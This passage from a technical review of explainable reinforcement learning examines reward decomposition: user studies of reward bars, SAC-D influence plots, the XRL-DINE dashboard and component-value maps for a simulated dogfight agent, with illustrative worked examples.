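The comparison summaries used a random sample of recorded states, in which common situations appear most often. Septon and colleagues tested both ways of choosing states, with and without reward bars, giving four groups in each study. They recruited 164 people online for each study and kept 127 for Highway and 159 for Pac-Man after screening. Summaries of highway agents had eight states, and those of Pac-Man agents had five. The highway charts showed bars for all five actions, while the Pac-Man charts showed them only for the chosen action.

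Participants had to work out the priorities of four highway agents and three Pac-Man agents. For each pair of reward types, such as speeding up and changing lanes, they said which the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. Groups without bars watched short video clips. Groups with bars saw still images, because the bars take time to read and change from state to state, so they saw less of what happened before and after each decision.

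In both studies, each group that saw reward bars outperformed each group that did not, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for Highway and below 0.001 for Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant overall difference only in Pac-Man, among people who did not see the bars (p = 0.002).

Septon and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but they report success rates for two agents, each with priorities close in value. The highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The Pac-Man agent's values for blue ghosts were only slightly higher than those for normal pills.

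| | Highway: speed over lane changes | Pac-Man: ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and bars | 55% | 31% |
| Random states and bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS only | 26% | 30% |
| Random states only | 18% | 12% |

Septon and colleagues take this as a sign that summaries help when the bars are too close to give a clear answer. The evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for the 55% (41% to 69%) and the 44% (34% to 54%) overlap heavily. Someone guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. By that standard, even the most successful groups did not identify the Pac-Man agent's preference.

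The choice of states mattered more in an earlier experiment that paired HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 133 people had to pick out the objects that mattered most to three Pac-Man agents. The effect of HIGHLIGHTS was 0.34 without saliency maps and 0.58 with them, on a scale where 0 means no difference between two groups and 1 means everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other. Saliency maps did not significantly improve the scores.

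Reward bars may have done so much better partly because the task suited them, a possibility Septon and colleagues raise themselves. Participants had to say which reward type an agent preferred, and the bars come very close to showing the answer. The overlap was greater in Pac-Man, where the researchers had determined the correct answers by watching the agents' component values, which the bars display, as well as their actions.

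Both studies also used agents trained with HRA, which learns each component as though the agent pursued that reward type alone. As a result, the bars for positive rewards tend to be too high, and penalties tend to be understated. The bar for dying, for example, is calculated as though Pac-Man will do nothing but stay alive after the current move. An operator would worry more about this understated danger than about overstated rewards. The highway charts had no bar for crashes.

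This doesn't invalidate the result, because HRA agents choose their actions by adding up these numbers. Participants learned which reward types weighed most in the agents' choices. The studies don't show that anyone could use the bars to predict how many points an agent would collect or how often it would die. HIGHLIGHTS uses the same values to score states, so HRA's errors may also have affected which states were selected.

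### Turning component values into sentences

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) present this information in words rather than a chart in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Alongside the agent, they train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. When a user asks why the agent did not do something else, a program simulates both courses of action, compares the predictors' values along the two paths, and fills in a template. In one example, the explanation is that going down leads through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

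The agent itself can stay as it is, since the predictors only learn from its experience. But their values are not component values in the usual sense. The basic training rule is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c. Each predictor has its own maximum, as in HRA, but penalties count as positive numbers. The predictor for a danger therefore looks for the surest way into it. Next to an obstacle its value is high even if the agent would never touch the obstacle, whereas a correct component value for that penalty would be close to zero. The predictor indicates how near a danger is, and not how much harm to expect.

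In the first of two studies, 81 people watched an agent cross a small grid to a green square and predicted whether it would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round so that everyone's guess was wrong, and counted the predictions in the next two rounds. Participants received either an explanation in sentences, a heat map of the agent's total values, two average total values such as 9.84 and 9.66, or no explanation.

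| | Both predictions correct | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from influence predictors | 86% | 81% |
| Average total values | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map of total values | 63% | 32% |
| No explanation | 55% | |

For the predictions, the only statistically significant difference was between sentences and no explanation. On a five-point scale, people rated the sentences 4.38 for being understandable, compared with 3.28 for the average values and 3.00 for the heat map. The sentences had the highest average rating on every question, including satisfaction, except whether the explanations helped people judge when to trust the agent.

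The second study, with 96 people and 15 influence predictors, used a harder game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent had to find a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones, so that trees became rocks and zombies became ducks, to stop participants from relying on their knowledge of Minecraft. Among people who received sentences, the share who predicted correctly rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% after it. The share stayed at 28% among people who saw total values and fell from 38% to 34% among those who received no explanation.

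People given sentences were also better at ranking the factors behind the agent's choices, although their explanation had listed the most influential ones. Both studies compared information about separate reward sources with total values, and the results favoured the separate sources. Neither included reward bars, so they can't show whether sentences work better than bars.

### Whether numbers overwhelm viewers

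Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, objects to such charts in general, arguing that an agent's numerical rewards and costs are overwhelming and unintuitive to people when the policy or the environment is complex. The only support Narayan cites is a 2014 neurobiology article on reinforcement learning and human behaviour, which did not test explanations. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports finding no earlier study that had used human subjects to compare a broad set of reward explanations across several formats and domains.

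The best evidence for the objection that bars are too much for people comes from Anderson and colleagues, whose participants struggled with bars and saliency maps together. But that is a problem of combining two explanations, and it doesn't show that bars alone are too much. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, after a short introduction and a quiz, people recruited online read bars well enough to outperform those who watched videos. The advantage was statistically clearer in Pac-Man, with four bars per chart, than in Highway, with fifteen. This could reflect a limit on how many bars people can handle, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

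The amount of information shown can't be the only difficulty. In the first study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 38% of those who saw average total values called the explanation not useful, though they had only two numbers to compare. A gap between 9.84 and 9.66 is easy to see but doesn't explain the choice, as splitting the values by reward type is meant to do.

Narayan's own experiment suggests that people readily reason this way. In it, 39 participants learned two robots' policies from demonstrations and then predicted the robots' paths. The teaching methods tested made no significant difference. But most of the participants whom Narayan asked to explain their answers talked about rewards, costs and the trade-offs between them, although nobody had shown them any component values. Those who did generally predicted better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal.

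Neither Anderson and colleagues nor Septon and colleagues showed their participants the minimal sufficient explanation, the obvious remedy for overload. Newer studies have examined other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people that tested whether its explanations help them find the causes of an agent's failures with less mental effort. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants watched a strategy game and rated causal graphs of the agent's behaviour. The experiments by Anderson and colleagues and by Septon and colleagues remain the most direct evidence on reward bars. They support the limited claim that bars help people without AI training to see what an agent is weighing up, as long as there are few bars and they don't compete with other displays.

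### Why a series of charts does not describe the whole policy

Each of these charts covers a single state, so someone has to choose which states to show. Huber points out that studies of local explanations make this choice implicitly and that it may substantially affect what participants understand. Anderson and colleagues chose which decisions to show partly for variety. A random sample favours common situations and can easily miss rare ones, while HIGHLIGHTS favours states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the total value.

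A state can involve an important trade-off between reward types even when its actions differ little in total value. In the earlier example, a risky action is worth 1.09 in total, despite an expected penalty, and a safer one is worth 1.08 with no penalty. If the agent has no other options, the gap is 0.01, so HIGHLIGHTS would rank the state near the bottom. But an operator would want to see this state, because a slight change in the situation could switch the agent from the risky action to the safe one.

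Even a well-chosen series of charts leaves gaps between its states. For example, progress may dominate the chart for an empty road, and the crash penalty may dominate the chart for heavy traffic. The two charts don't show at what traffic density the switch happens, whether it is gradual or sudden, or whether it also depends on speed. To find out, a developer has to compute the component values at many closely spaced states and plot them together.

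## Plots over a run and over training, 2022

A developer can also follow an agent over time, beyond a single decision. One kind of line chart plots the component value for each reward type at every step of a run. Another shows how the agent changed during training. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI used both kinds to find out why agents were learning badly. Their agents control engines and motors, and a bar chart with a group of bars for every action can't cover those.

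### Component values for continuous actions

A walking robot's action is a set of motor commands, each of which can be any number within a range. There are infinitely many such actions, so the agent can't compute a Q-value for each one and take the highest. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network to pick the action and a separate critic network to estimate its Q-value. Training adjusts the critic to match the rewards the agent receives when following the policy, and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated Q-values.

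MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic's estimate by giving the critic one output per reward type. They train each output with the algorithm's usual rule, but only on rewards of its own type. To update the policy, they add the outputs to recover the total value. The method works with many actor-critic algorithms, and they apply it to soft actor-critic (SAC) to make SAC-D.

In SAC-D, the training targets for all outputs use the same next action, drawn from the policy network, so it avoids HRA's error of assuming a different future for each reward type. But SAC chooses actions somewhat randomly during training, and MacGlashan and colleagues turned this randomness off when they evaluated the trained agents. The forecasts may therefore be slightly too low wherever a small random movement is dangerous, a milder form of the bias in decomposed SARSA.

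SAC needed two further changes before the split version worked well. The first concerns its critics. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower estimate in its training targets, because the policy seeks out actions with high estimates, including those that are high by mistake. The obvious way to extend this to component values is to take the lower estimate for each reward type separately. An invented example shows what goes wrong:

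| | Progress | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Second critic | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Lower estimate for each type | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Critic with the lower total (SAC-D) | 10 | −4 | 6 |

Taking the lower value for each type gives a total of 4, lower than either critic's own total. SAC-D avoids this underestimate by comparing the critics' totals and taking all its component values from the critic with the lower total. HRA makes the opposite error, giving a total that is too high.

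The other change deals with conflicts between reward types. The outputs share most of the network, so an adjustment that improves the crash forecast can make the progress forecast worse, and a reward type with very large errors can outweigh the others. MacGlashan and colleagues used CAGrad, a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks, treating each reward type as a task. At every training step, CAGrad reweights the adjustments to maximize the improvement in the reward type that benefits least. In practice, it tended to give the lowest weights to the types with the largest errors.

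### What splitting the critic costs

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the method on eight standard simulated tasks: Lunar Lander and seven in which a body has to walk, run or hop. The reward in each task was already a sum of parts, so the team only had to expose those parts. They trained each version ten times per task, with settings that other researchers had published for ordinary SAC.

| Version | Reward collected, compared with SAC | Training steps per second on one task |
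|---|---|---|
| SAC | | 174 |
| Split critic without further changes | Clearly lower overall | |
| SAC-D | Similar or slightly lower on most tasks, much lower on one | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | Slightly higher overall, but more variable | 26 |

SAC-D did badly on Ant, a task in which a four-legged body has to move forward. Even an untrained Ant agent seldom fails badly enough to end the run early. An early end cuts off all future progress, motor costs and bonuses for staying healthy, so the correct component values change suddenly, and the network had seen few examples of this. The resulting errors were large enough to destabilise training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAC was less affected because progress and motor costs have opposite signs and partly cancel in the total. When they removed the early endings, the gap between SAC-D and SAC became much smaller.

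With CAGrad, developers can have component values without losing performance, but training runs at less than a sixth of SAC's speed. They might be able to do without CAGrad by handling the ends of runs carefully, or speed it up with a better solver for the extra calculation it performs at each step. The benchmark measured only the rewards that agents collected, so MacGlashan and colleagues used a plot to check whether the individual component values were right.

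### Forecasts against received rewards

The plot covers one run, with time on the horizontal axis and two lines for each reward type. One line shows the component value at each step, and the other shows the return from rewards of that type from that step to the end of the run. A developer can compute the return only after the run ends.

The lines need not match exactly, because a component value is an average and a single run can turn out better or worse. An agent that correctly forecasts a small risk of crashing will look too pessimistic in every run that goes well. But if the lines differ in the same way run after run, the forecast is probably wrong.

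For a trained Lunar Lander agent, the forecasts generally followed the returns well. Near the end of the run, they all went flat. That was correct for most reward types, because little of those rewards remained, but the landing return was still rising. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point reward is worth about 78 when it is 25 steps away and 100 at the last step, so a correct forecast should rise during the delay. The agent's forecast could not rise because the craft was standing still and the network received the same input at every step.

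The remedy was a new input that measures how long the craft has been motionless. To test it, they recorded 2,000 runs of the trained agent and fitted two new networks to the landing returns, one with the extra input and one without. They compared the networks' forecasts over the last 25 steps of another 200 runs, all of which landed successfully. The extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 points to 1.05 and raised the correlation between forecast and return from 0.52 to nearly 1.

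This is strong evidence that the diagnosis was right. The fault did little harm because the agent could already land, and nothing it did after touchdown mattered much. The same fault could be serious in a task where the agent still has to make decisions that depend on the missing information. A chart of the total value might also have shown a mismatch, but the separate lines immediately showed that landing was the reward type to investigate.

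Some errors are visible without the returns. A plot of the crash component, with one line per training run, showed the crash forecasts rising above zero, as described earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by capping training targets at zero and penalizing positive forecasts. To make the fault easier to see, they had reduced the agent's store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, so the plot exaggerates the error expected under normal settings.

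### Influence: how strongly a reward type pulls on the action

Plots of component values show how much reward the agent expects but not which reward types are steering it. For that, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a measure called influence. Ideally, it would compare two agents, one trained on the full reward and one trained without reward type i. The influence of type i in a state s would be the distance between the actions that the two agents choose there:

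I*ᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

π* is the best policy for the full reward, and π*₋ᵢ is the best policy for the reward without type i. Computing this would require training another agent for each reward type, so MacGlashan and colleagues take two shortcuts.

The first step is to keep the trained critic and leave reward type i out of the sum, which gives a reduced total Q₋ᵢ. The next is to compare the action that maximises Q with the one that maximises Q₋ᵢ. This needs no retraining, but the remaining component values are still calculated as if the agent will return to its old policy after the current action.

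Finding the best of infinitely many actions is still slow. The other shortcut is to look only at the small step that training would take from the agent's current action, ā, towards a higher value. That step is λ∇Q(s, ā), where λ is a step size and the gradient ∇Q lists how steeply the total value rises or falls as each part of the action changes. The influence is the difference between the step with type i and the step without it:

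Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by the weighted component value wᵢQᵢ, the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ|‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖. Influence is thus the steepness of one component value around the chosen action, scaled by the size of that component's weight. To compare reward types, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each influence by the sum of all influences, which gives fractional influences that add up to 1.

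An example illustrating the measure has three components and an action made up of two numbers. Each component's value forms a landscape over the possible actions. Component 2 has a high influence because without it, the agent would move towards the peak of component 1. Component 1 has a low influence because component 2 outweighs it. Component 3 also has little influence, despite its large value, because its landscape is almost level and the agent receives most of that value whatever it does.

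The same thing can happen with a single number, such as the speed of a driving agent. The figures are invented, and all weights are 1:

| Reward type | Component value | Change per unit of extra speed | Fractional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 3 | +4.0 | 78% |
| Crash penalty | −2 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Staying on the road | 50 | +0.1 | 2% |

Staying on the road has by far the largest component value but hardly affects the choice of speed.

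Because of the shortcuts, no reward type can have a fractional influence above 50% at a peak of the total value, where its change has to cancel the combined changes of the others. In the table, the changes add up to +3.1, so the agent would gain by driving faster. At the best speed, they would add up to zero. They might be +2.0, −2.1 and +0.1, which gives fractional influences of 48%, 50% and 2%. A fractional influence well above half therefore means that the action is not at a peak. The policy may still be learning, the action may be at the limit of its range, or SAC's bonus for randomness may be keeping it away from the peak. Two influences near 50% may mean that two strong rewards increase with opposite changes to the action, but the plot doesn't show how far the action would move if one of them were removed.

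### Influence along one walk

MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence over time for one run of a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The robot's reward includes a term for forward progress, a penalty for falling, and smaller terms for motor use and head movement. Forward progress had much more influence than the penalty for falling during most of the run, but the penalty had more influence at two points.

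At the first point, the robot was about to fall into a pit. Once it had steadied itself, forward progress became dominant again. At the second point, the robot reached an obstacle it could not get past, and the penalty for falling remained dominant. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the agent prefers standing to falling if it can't move forward. They add that if the obstacle is passable, the agent may need to explore more in training.

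A series of bar charts could easily have missed both moments, since someone would have had to pick the right steps from the run. The line chart shows when the moments occurred but not why, so MacGlashan and colleagues had to match the lines with what the robot was doing. A plot of one run also doesn't cover situations that didn't occur in it, such as a wider pit or a faster approach.

### Influence over the course of training

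Another plot shows how the influence of each reward type changes over training. At each stage, MacGlashan and colleagues average each type's fractional influence over many states and stack the averages as coloured bands that fill the height of the chart. A wider band means a higher average influence. They sort the bands so that the type with the most influence at the end of training is at the bottom.

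In the Lunar Lander plots, averaged over ten training runs, the band for the crash penalty started wide and later narrowed, which suggests that the agent first learned to avoid crashes. The landing reward had almost no influence early on, because an agent that never lands can't learn what landing is worth. The bands for the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed stayed wide throughout, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the agent may rely on these rewards too much. Three years earlier, Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen shaping rewards dominate the agent's decisions in the same game, using a different algorithm and kind of chart. This agreement suggests that the cause is the game's reward design rather than either learning method.

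Several reward types never had much influence. MacGlashan and colleagues say these might be unnecessary or might need more attention, and the plot doesn't show which. An average hides reward types that matter only at rare moments. In the robot's walk, the penalty for falling outweighed the others only twice, and a developer who deleted it because its band in the plot was thin might get a robot that walks into pits.

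### The walker that stood still

The plots were most useful for a problem early in the same two-legged robot's training. A robot that moves at random on the obstacle course is far more likely to fall over than to walk. Many agents therefore went through a phase of standing still, which avoids the penalty for falling but earns no reward for progress.

MacGlashan and colleagues found the cause by reading two plots together. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than forward progress, which overtook it only as the agent improved. In that early period, the forecasts and returns for forward progress were both close to zero, so the agent neither moved forward nor expected to. The researchers concluded that the penalty, which is easy to discover, was discouraging the agent from exploring.

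They tested this by gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1. The critic learns each component's value without its weight, so it could keep learning the penalty for falling while that penalty barely affected the policy. Over ten training runs, agents with the rising weight made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than agents with a constant weight.

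A further plot shows that forward progress has the higher influence from early on in these agents. This alone would be weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct, because influence includes the weight, and a penalty with a weight of 0.01 is bound to have little influence. The distance the robots covered is independent evidence for the diagnosis. These agents learned faster, but agents with a constant weight also learn to walk well in the end. MacGlashan and colleagues present their examples as demonstrations of a way of working, and they didn't measure whether other developers would find faults sooner with these plots than by trial and error.

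They list several limits besides the one described earlier on changing weights without retraining. The method needs a reward with several parts, and they studied only weighted sums. It works best with algorithms that learn Q-values. In algorithms that adjust the policy directly from recorded returns, the link between the component values and the agent's decisions is weaker. Influence can't be computed without a critic that takes the action as an input, because there is then no slope to measure.

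### Dashboards for software that adapts itself

*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, a dashboard that shows component values to software engineers. Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration while running. An agent that makes these changes and keeps learning in operation produces far more decisions than an engineer can inspect, so XRL-DINE flags the ones that may be worth inspecting.

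The dashboard plots the state of the system and the rewards received for each type as lines over time, with the sequence of actions below. Selecting a time step opens two bar charts. The first shows the expected reward of each type for every action. The second subtracts the lowest of these values for each reward type, which removes whatever the agent expects regardless of its choice. In a published example, the first chart's axis runs from −20 to 40 and the second's from 0 to 3, so almost all the differences between actions would be hard to see in the first chart.

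XRL-DINE places two kinds of flag on the timeline. A conflict flag appears when the expected rewards of one type differ widely between actions and the agent does not choose the action with the highest. An extremum flag appears when all available actions would lead to states with a higher value than the current one, or all to states with a lower value, either for one reward type or for the agent as a whole. The dashboard uses an extra network to predict the next state for each action, so extremum flags also depend on that network's accuracy. Neither kind of flag directly marks the moments when one reward type dominates, so an engineer has to identify those from the bars.

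The conflict flag was called "Important Interaction" in 2022 and "Uncertain Action" a year later, although the idea behind the calculation stayed the same. The newer name is easy to misread because a flagged decision can involve a trade-off but little uncertainty, as when one reward type strongly favours one action but another action clearly has the highest total value. The number of flags also depends heavily on a threshold that the engineer sets. Over 62,000 time steps, Feit and colleagues could vary the proportion of flagged decisions from almost none to all.

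They tried the dashboard on a simulated web application whose agent can add or remove servers, or show more or less optional content, such as recommendations. Its three reward types are user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. When the number of requests rose, the agent cut the optional content, giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low. For a dozen steps, the revenue component favoured adding a server, but the agent didn't add one.

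A reward type with a tall bar may not determine the agent's choice, as the last of these steps shows. The agent chose to change nothing, and user satisfaction contributed most to that choice. But satisfaction alone would not have put it ahead of adding a server. It came out ahead only with the much smaller contribution from running costs. An engineer who wanted the agent to add servers sooner could see from this that the cost reward is worth adjusting as well.

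The conflict flags need careful reading because XRL-DINE uses the update rule of Juozapaitis and colleagues, in which every component value assumes that the agent follows its overall policy after the next action. If the revenue component is highest for adding a server, then adding one now and following that policy afterwards has the highest forecast revenue. An agent trained for revenue alone might choose differently.

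Feit and colleagues note that the explanations become hard to follow when reward types overlap or when actions take effect at different speeds. For example, a new server needs time to start, while cutting optional content works immediately. They also say the method does not yet identify causes and that they had tested it on only one system.

### What engineers could read from the dashboard

In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (2023), Metzger, Laufer and colleagues asked 54 people with a background in software engineering, mostly students or researchers, to answer eight multiple-choice questions using XRL-DINE. Participants saw 21 time steps of the web application but were not told the reward formulas or the weights. They had to work out, for example, why the agent had chosen an action and which goal an alternative would have served.

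On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for random guessing, and took a little over a minute per question. A third of them got all eight right. Success rates for individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. The two lowest were for questions about why the agent had made one decision instead of another, which is what component values are supposed to explain. Only 22 participants had correctly answered every control question about the introductory material, and this group scored 82%.

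Of the ratings for usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% negative. For ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative, and several participants criticised the visual design.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because people may do better just by using common sense about web servers. The study had no group without the dashboard to measure how much better. Metzger and colleagues left out such a group because they thought it would have no realistic chance of answering correctly. For the journal version, which has the same title, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) divided 73 software engineers into a group with XRL-DINE and a group without it. They also recorded how confident people were in their answers and how they used the dashboard.

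That design tests whether the dashboard is better than no dashboard. It can't separate the effect of the flags and the timeline from the effect of the bars, because the control group had none of them. In 2023, Metzger and colleagues had suggested comparing XRL-DINE with each of the two techniques it combines, one of which is reward decomposition. That comparison would show whether engineers who already have the bars gain anything from seeing them in a timeline with flags.

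## Mapping expectations over the range of situations, 2024

To make a value map, the developer lays out a grid of states, computes the component values at every point and displays them there, usually as colours. The map can therefore include situations that a line chart of a single run would miss. In 2024, Saldiran and colleagues made such maps for an agent that flies a fighter aircraft in a simulated dogfight, an idea that came partly from earlier projects.

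### Earlier heat maps and dominant rewards

In their survey, Milani and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Beyret and colleagues that divides an agent's task into subtasks and shows the Q-values for each one as a heat map over the environment. The method does not split the Q-values by reward type.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents one map per reward type for a robot arm that picks up objects. The robot sees the scene from above, and each pixel marks a place where it could perform a ready-made grasping movement. One network scores every pixel for the object's shape and another for its colour. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube that scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, a total of 1.073. A red cube scored higher for shape, at 0.745, but only 0.017 for colour, a total of 0.762.

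Each pixel in these maps represents a possible action in one state, so the maps are not a global explanation, though they look like one. They are equivalent to a bar chart with thousands of actions, laid out over a picture of the scene. To describe the whole policy, a map has to vary the state and let the policy choose the action.

Two master's theses from Delft University of Technology applied reward decomposition to aviation. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained an agent to steer one aircraft clear of another. The agent lost 100 points if the two came too close and 5 for each change of heading, and a third reward type kept it pointed towards its destination. Hermans used bar charts to show the expected rewards for the six possible commands at single moments. Ten seconds into one conflict, the expected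 rewards for coming too close were negative for every command. At 40 seconds they were positive, which is an error because this reward type can only bring a penalty. A map of that component could show how far such an error extends, which two bar charts can't.

Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, trained a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. Lemos proposed "dominant reward explanations" to give users a more global view than a comparison of two actions can. Saldiran and colleagues also look for dominant reward types, but over regions of an air battle.

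### The simulated dogfight

The team began with local explanations, which cover single moments. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, gave two examples of how reward decomposition could help people evaluate and debug such an agent. But the component values often changed suddenly between nearby states, so bars for single moments were hard to follow during a fight.

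When an earlier agent built by Saldiran and colleagues fought a copy of itself in three dimensions, the two sides did not do equally well, even from symmetrical starting positions. To study such inconsistencies, the team moved to a simpler two-dimensional simulation. Each aircraft has a position, a heading and a speed between 100 and 250 metres per second. At each step, the agent chooses one of nine actions, which combine speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with turning left, turning right or flying straight.

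The agent has three reward types, named after standard measurements in air combat:

| Reward type | Measurement it depends on | What the agent should aim for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (antenna train angle) | Angle from the agent's direction of flight to the line towards the target | Pointing at the target, near 0° | 0.4 |
| AA (aspect angle) | Angle from that line to the target's direction of flight | Being behind the target, near 0° | 0.4 |
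| LOS (line of sight) | Distance to the target | Within weapon range, but not dangerously close | 0.2 |

Both angles run from −180° to 180°. At an ATA angle of 180°, the target is directly behind the agent, and at an AA angle of 180°, the target is pointing straight at the agent. The same abbreviations are used for the angles and the rewards. On a map, the axes show the angles and the colours show the expected rewards.

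Saldiran and colleagues could have combined angle and distance in one reward term to encourage the agent to close in while keeping the target in view. They avoided more complex rewards like this because a reward that is hard to interpret makes the expectations hard to interpret too. They took the distances for the LOS reward from AlphaDogfight, a simulated air-combat contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

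In this simulation, the ATA angle, the AA angle and the distance between the two aircraft determine their relative positions and headings. Both angles are measured clockwise, so their sum is the difference between the aircraft's headings. A flat map with one angle on each axis can therefore cover every such arrangement at a given distance, which would be impossible in most problems.

In training, the opponent moved at random, and every episode began with the aircraft in a random arrangement and at random speeds. Saldiran and colleagues drew the starting distance from a range of −1,000 to 1,000 metres. The aircraft therefore never began more than about 1,400 metres apart, even if that range applied to each axis separately.

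### Which future the values assume

Saldiran and colleagues train a separate network for each reward type and add up the three outputs to choose an action. They compute the training targets with double DQN, which uses the current network to pick the next action and an older copy of it to estimate that action's value. Using one network for both tends to make the forecasts too high.

That rule is complete for a single network, but with three networks it could mean either one shared next action, as in drDQN, or a separate next action for each component, as in HRA. Saldiran and colleagues write that the target uses "the action chosen by the original Q value function", which fits both versions.

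They also state that adding up the values before choosing an action prevents a "tragedy of the commons", in which each component maximises its own reward and leaves the whole agent worse off. But HRA also adds up the values before choosing, and its agent still failed in CliffWorld. To prevent the problem, the training target has to use the action with the highest sum, as Lu and colleagues, Hermans and Lemos all specify.

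The difference would affect the map's colours as well as the size of the forecasts. Suppose that from some position the agent will collect 12 points for pointing at the target and 6 for being behind it. If the second network's forecast is for an agent that only tries to get behind the target, it might be 11 instead of 6. The map would then show the two rewards as nearly equal, although the agent will collect twice as many points for pointing at the target.

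Saldiran and colleagues interpret every component value as a forecast under the agent's own policy. A developer who wants to use such a map should therefore first confirm in the training code that the updates for all components use the same next action. It is also worth running the agent from a sample of grid points and comparing its actual returns with the forecasts, as MacGlashan and colleagues did along single runs. Saldiran and colleagues tuned the training settings to reduce fluctuations in the component values, but this does not ensure that the forecasts are accurate.

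### Summaries by region

The simplest global summary divides the states into regions and describes each one with a few numbers. Saldiran and colleagues used four regions from the air-combat literature. The boundaries in the table ignore the signs of the angles:

| Region | ATA angle | AA angle | Typical situation | Part of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Up to 45° | 135° or more | The aircraft point at each other | 6% |
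| Offensive | Up to 90° | Any, except head-on cases | The target is ahead of the agent | 44% |
| Defensive | Over 90° | Over 90° | The target is behind the agent and facing it | 25% |
| Neutral | Over 90° | Under 90° | The aircraft face away from each other | 25% |

The last column follows from the boundaries if the grid is evenly spaced. The offensive region is seven times as large as the head-on region and covers very different situations. Its single average includes both the ideal position directly behind the target and an ATA angle of 60° with an AA angle of 170°, where the target is pointing almost straight at the agent while the agent is pointing well to one side.

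Saldiran and colleagues then divided each region according to the signs of the two angles. The map has four quadrants, with the ATA angle on the horizontal axis and the AA angle on the vertical axis, which gives sixteen areas in all. They did this to compare mirror-image situations. Swapping left and right in a dogfight reverses the signs of both angles, which moves a point from the upper right quadrant to the lower left, or from the upper left to the lower right. An agent that handled both sides equally well would have the same component values at matching points, so its map would look the same after a half-turn.

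For each area, they calculate every reward type's share, which they call its relative contribution. In a single state s, the share of reward type c is its component value for the chosen action, divided by the total value of that action:

share_c(s) = Q_c(s, π(s)) / Q(s, π(s))

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses. The dominant reward type is the one whose average share over the area is largest in absolute terms. An invented area with three states shows the calculation:

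| | ATA | AA | LOS | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Second state | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Third state | 3 | 9 | 3 | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| Average share | | | | 40%, 43%, 17% |

AA is narrowly the dominant reward type, and it has the largest share in only one of the three states. If the developer added up the component values before calculating the shares, ATA and AA would tie at 42%. Averaging the shares gives every state equal weight, while adding the values first gives more weight to states with high totals. Neither method is wrong, but the choice between them can change a close result. The dominant reward type should therefore always be reported with the shares.

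Taking absolute values is meant to make the rule work for penalties too, but when the signs are mixed, the shares are no longer fractions of a whole. If an agent expects +10 for progress and −8 for crashes, the total is 2, and the shares are 500% and −400%. Progress still correctly ranks first, but a few states like this can dominate the average for a region. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, 18, would give more sensible shares of 56% and 44%. When all the values have the same sign, both methods give the same shares.

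### From component values to colours

A regional table can't show what happens inside a region or exactly where the balance between rewards changes. For this, Saldiran and colleagues turn the component values at every grid point into a colour. The steps for one map are:

1. Choose a fixed distance between the aircraft, such as 1,000 metres.
2. For each pair of ATA and AA angles on the grid, work out the state and feed it to the three networks. Each network returns nine values, one per action.
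3. Add up the three values for each action and find the action with the highest total.
4. Take the three component values of that action, ignore their signs, and divide each by the largest of the three.
5. Use the results as the amounts of red, green and blue at that point.

In symbols, with every value taken for the chosen action:

- red = |Q_ATA| / m
- green = |Q_AA| / m
- blue = |Q_LOS| / m

where m is the largest of |Q_ATA|, |Q_AA| and |Q_LOS|. On a computer screen, an amount of 1 is full brightness for that colour and 0 is none.

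Three invented states show how this works:

| ATA, AA, LOS | Red, green, blue | Colour | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
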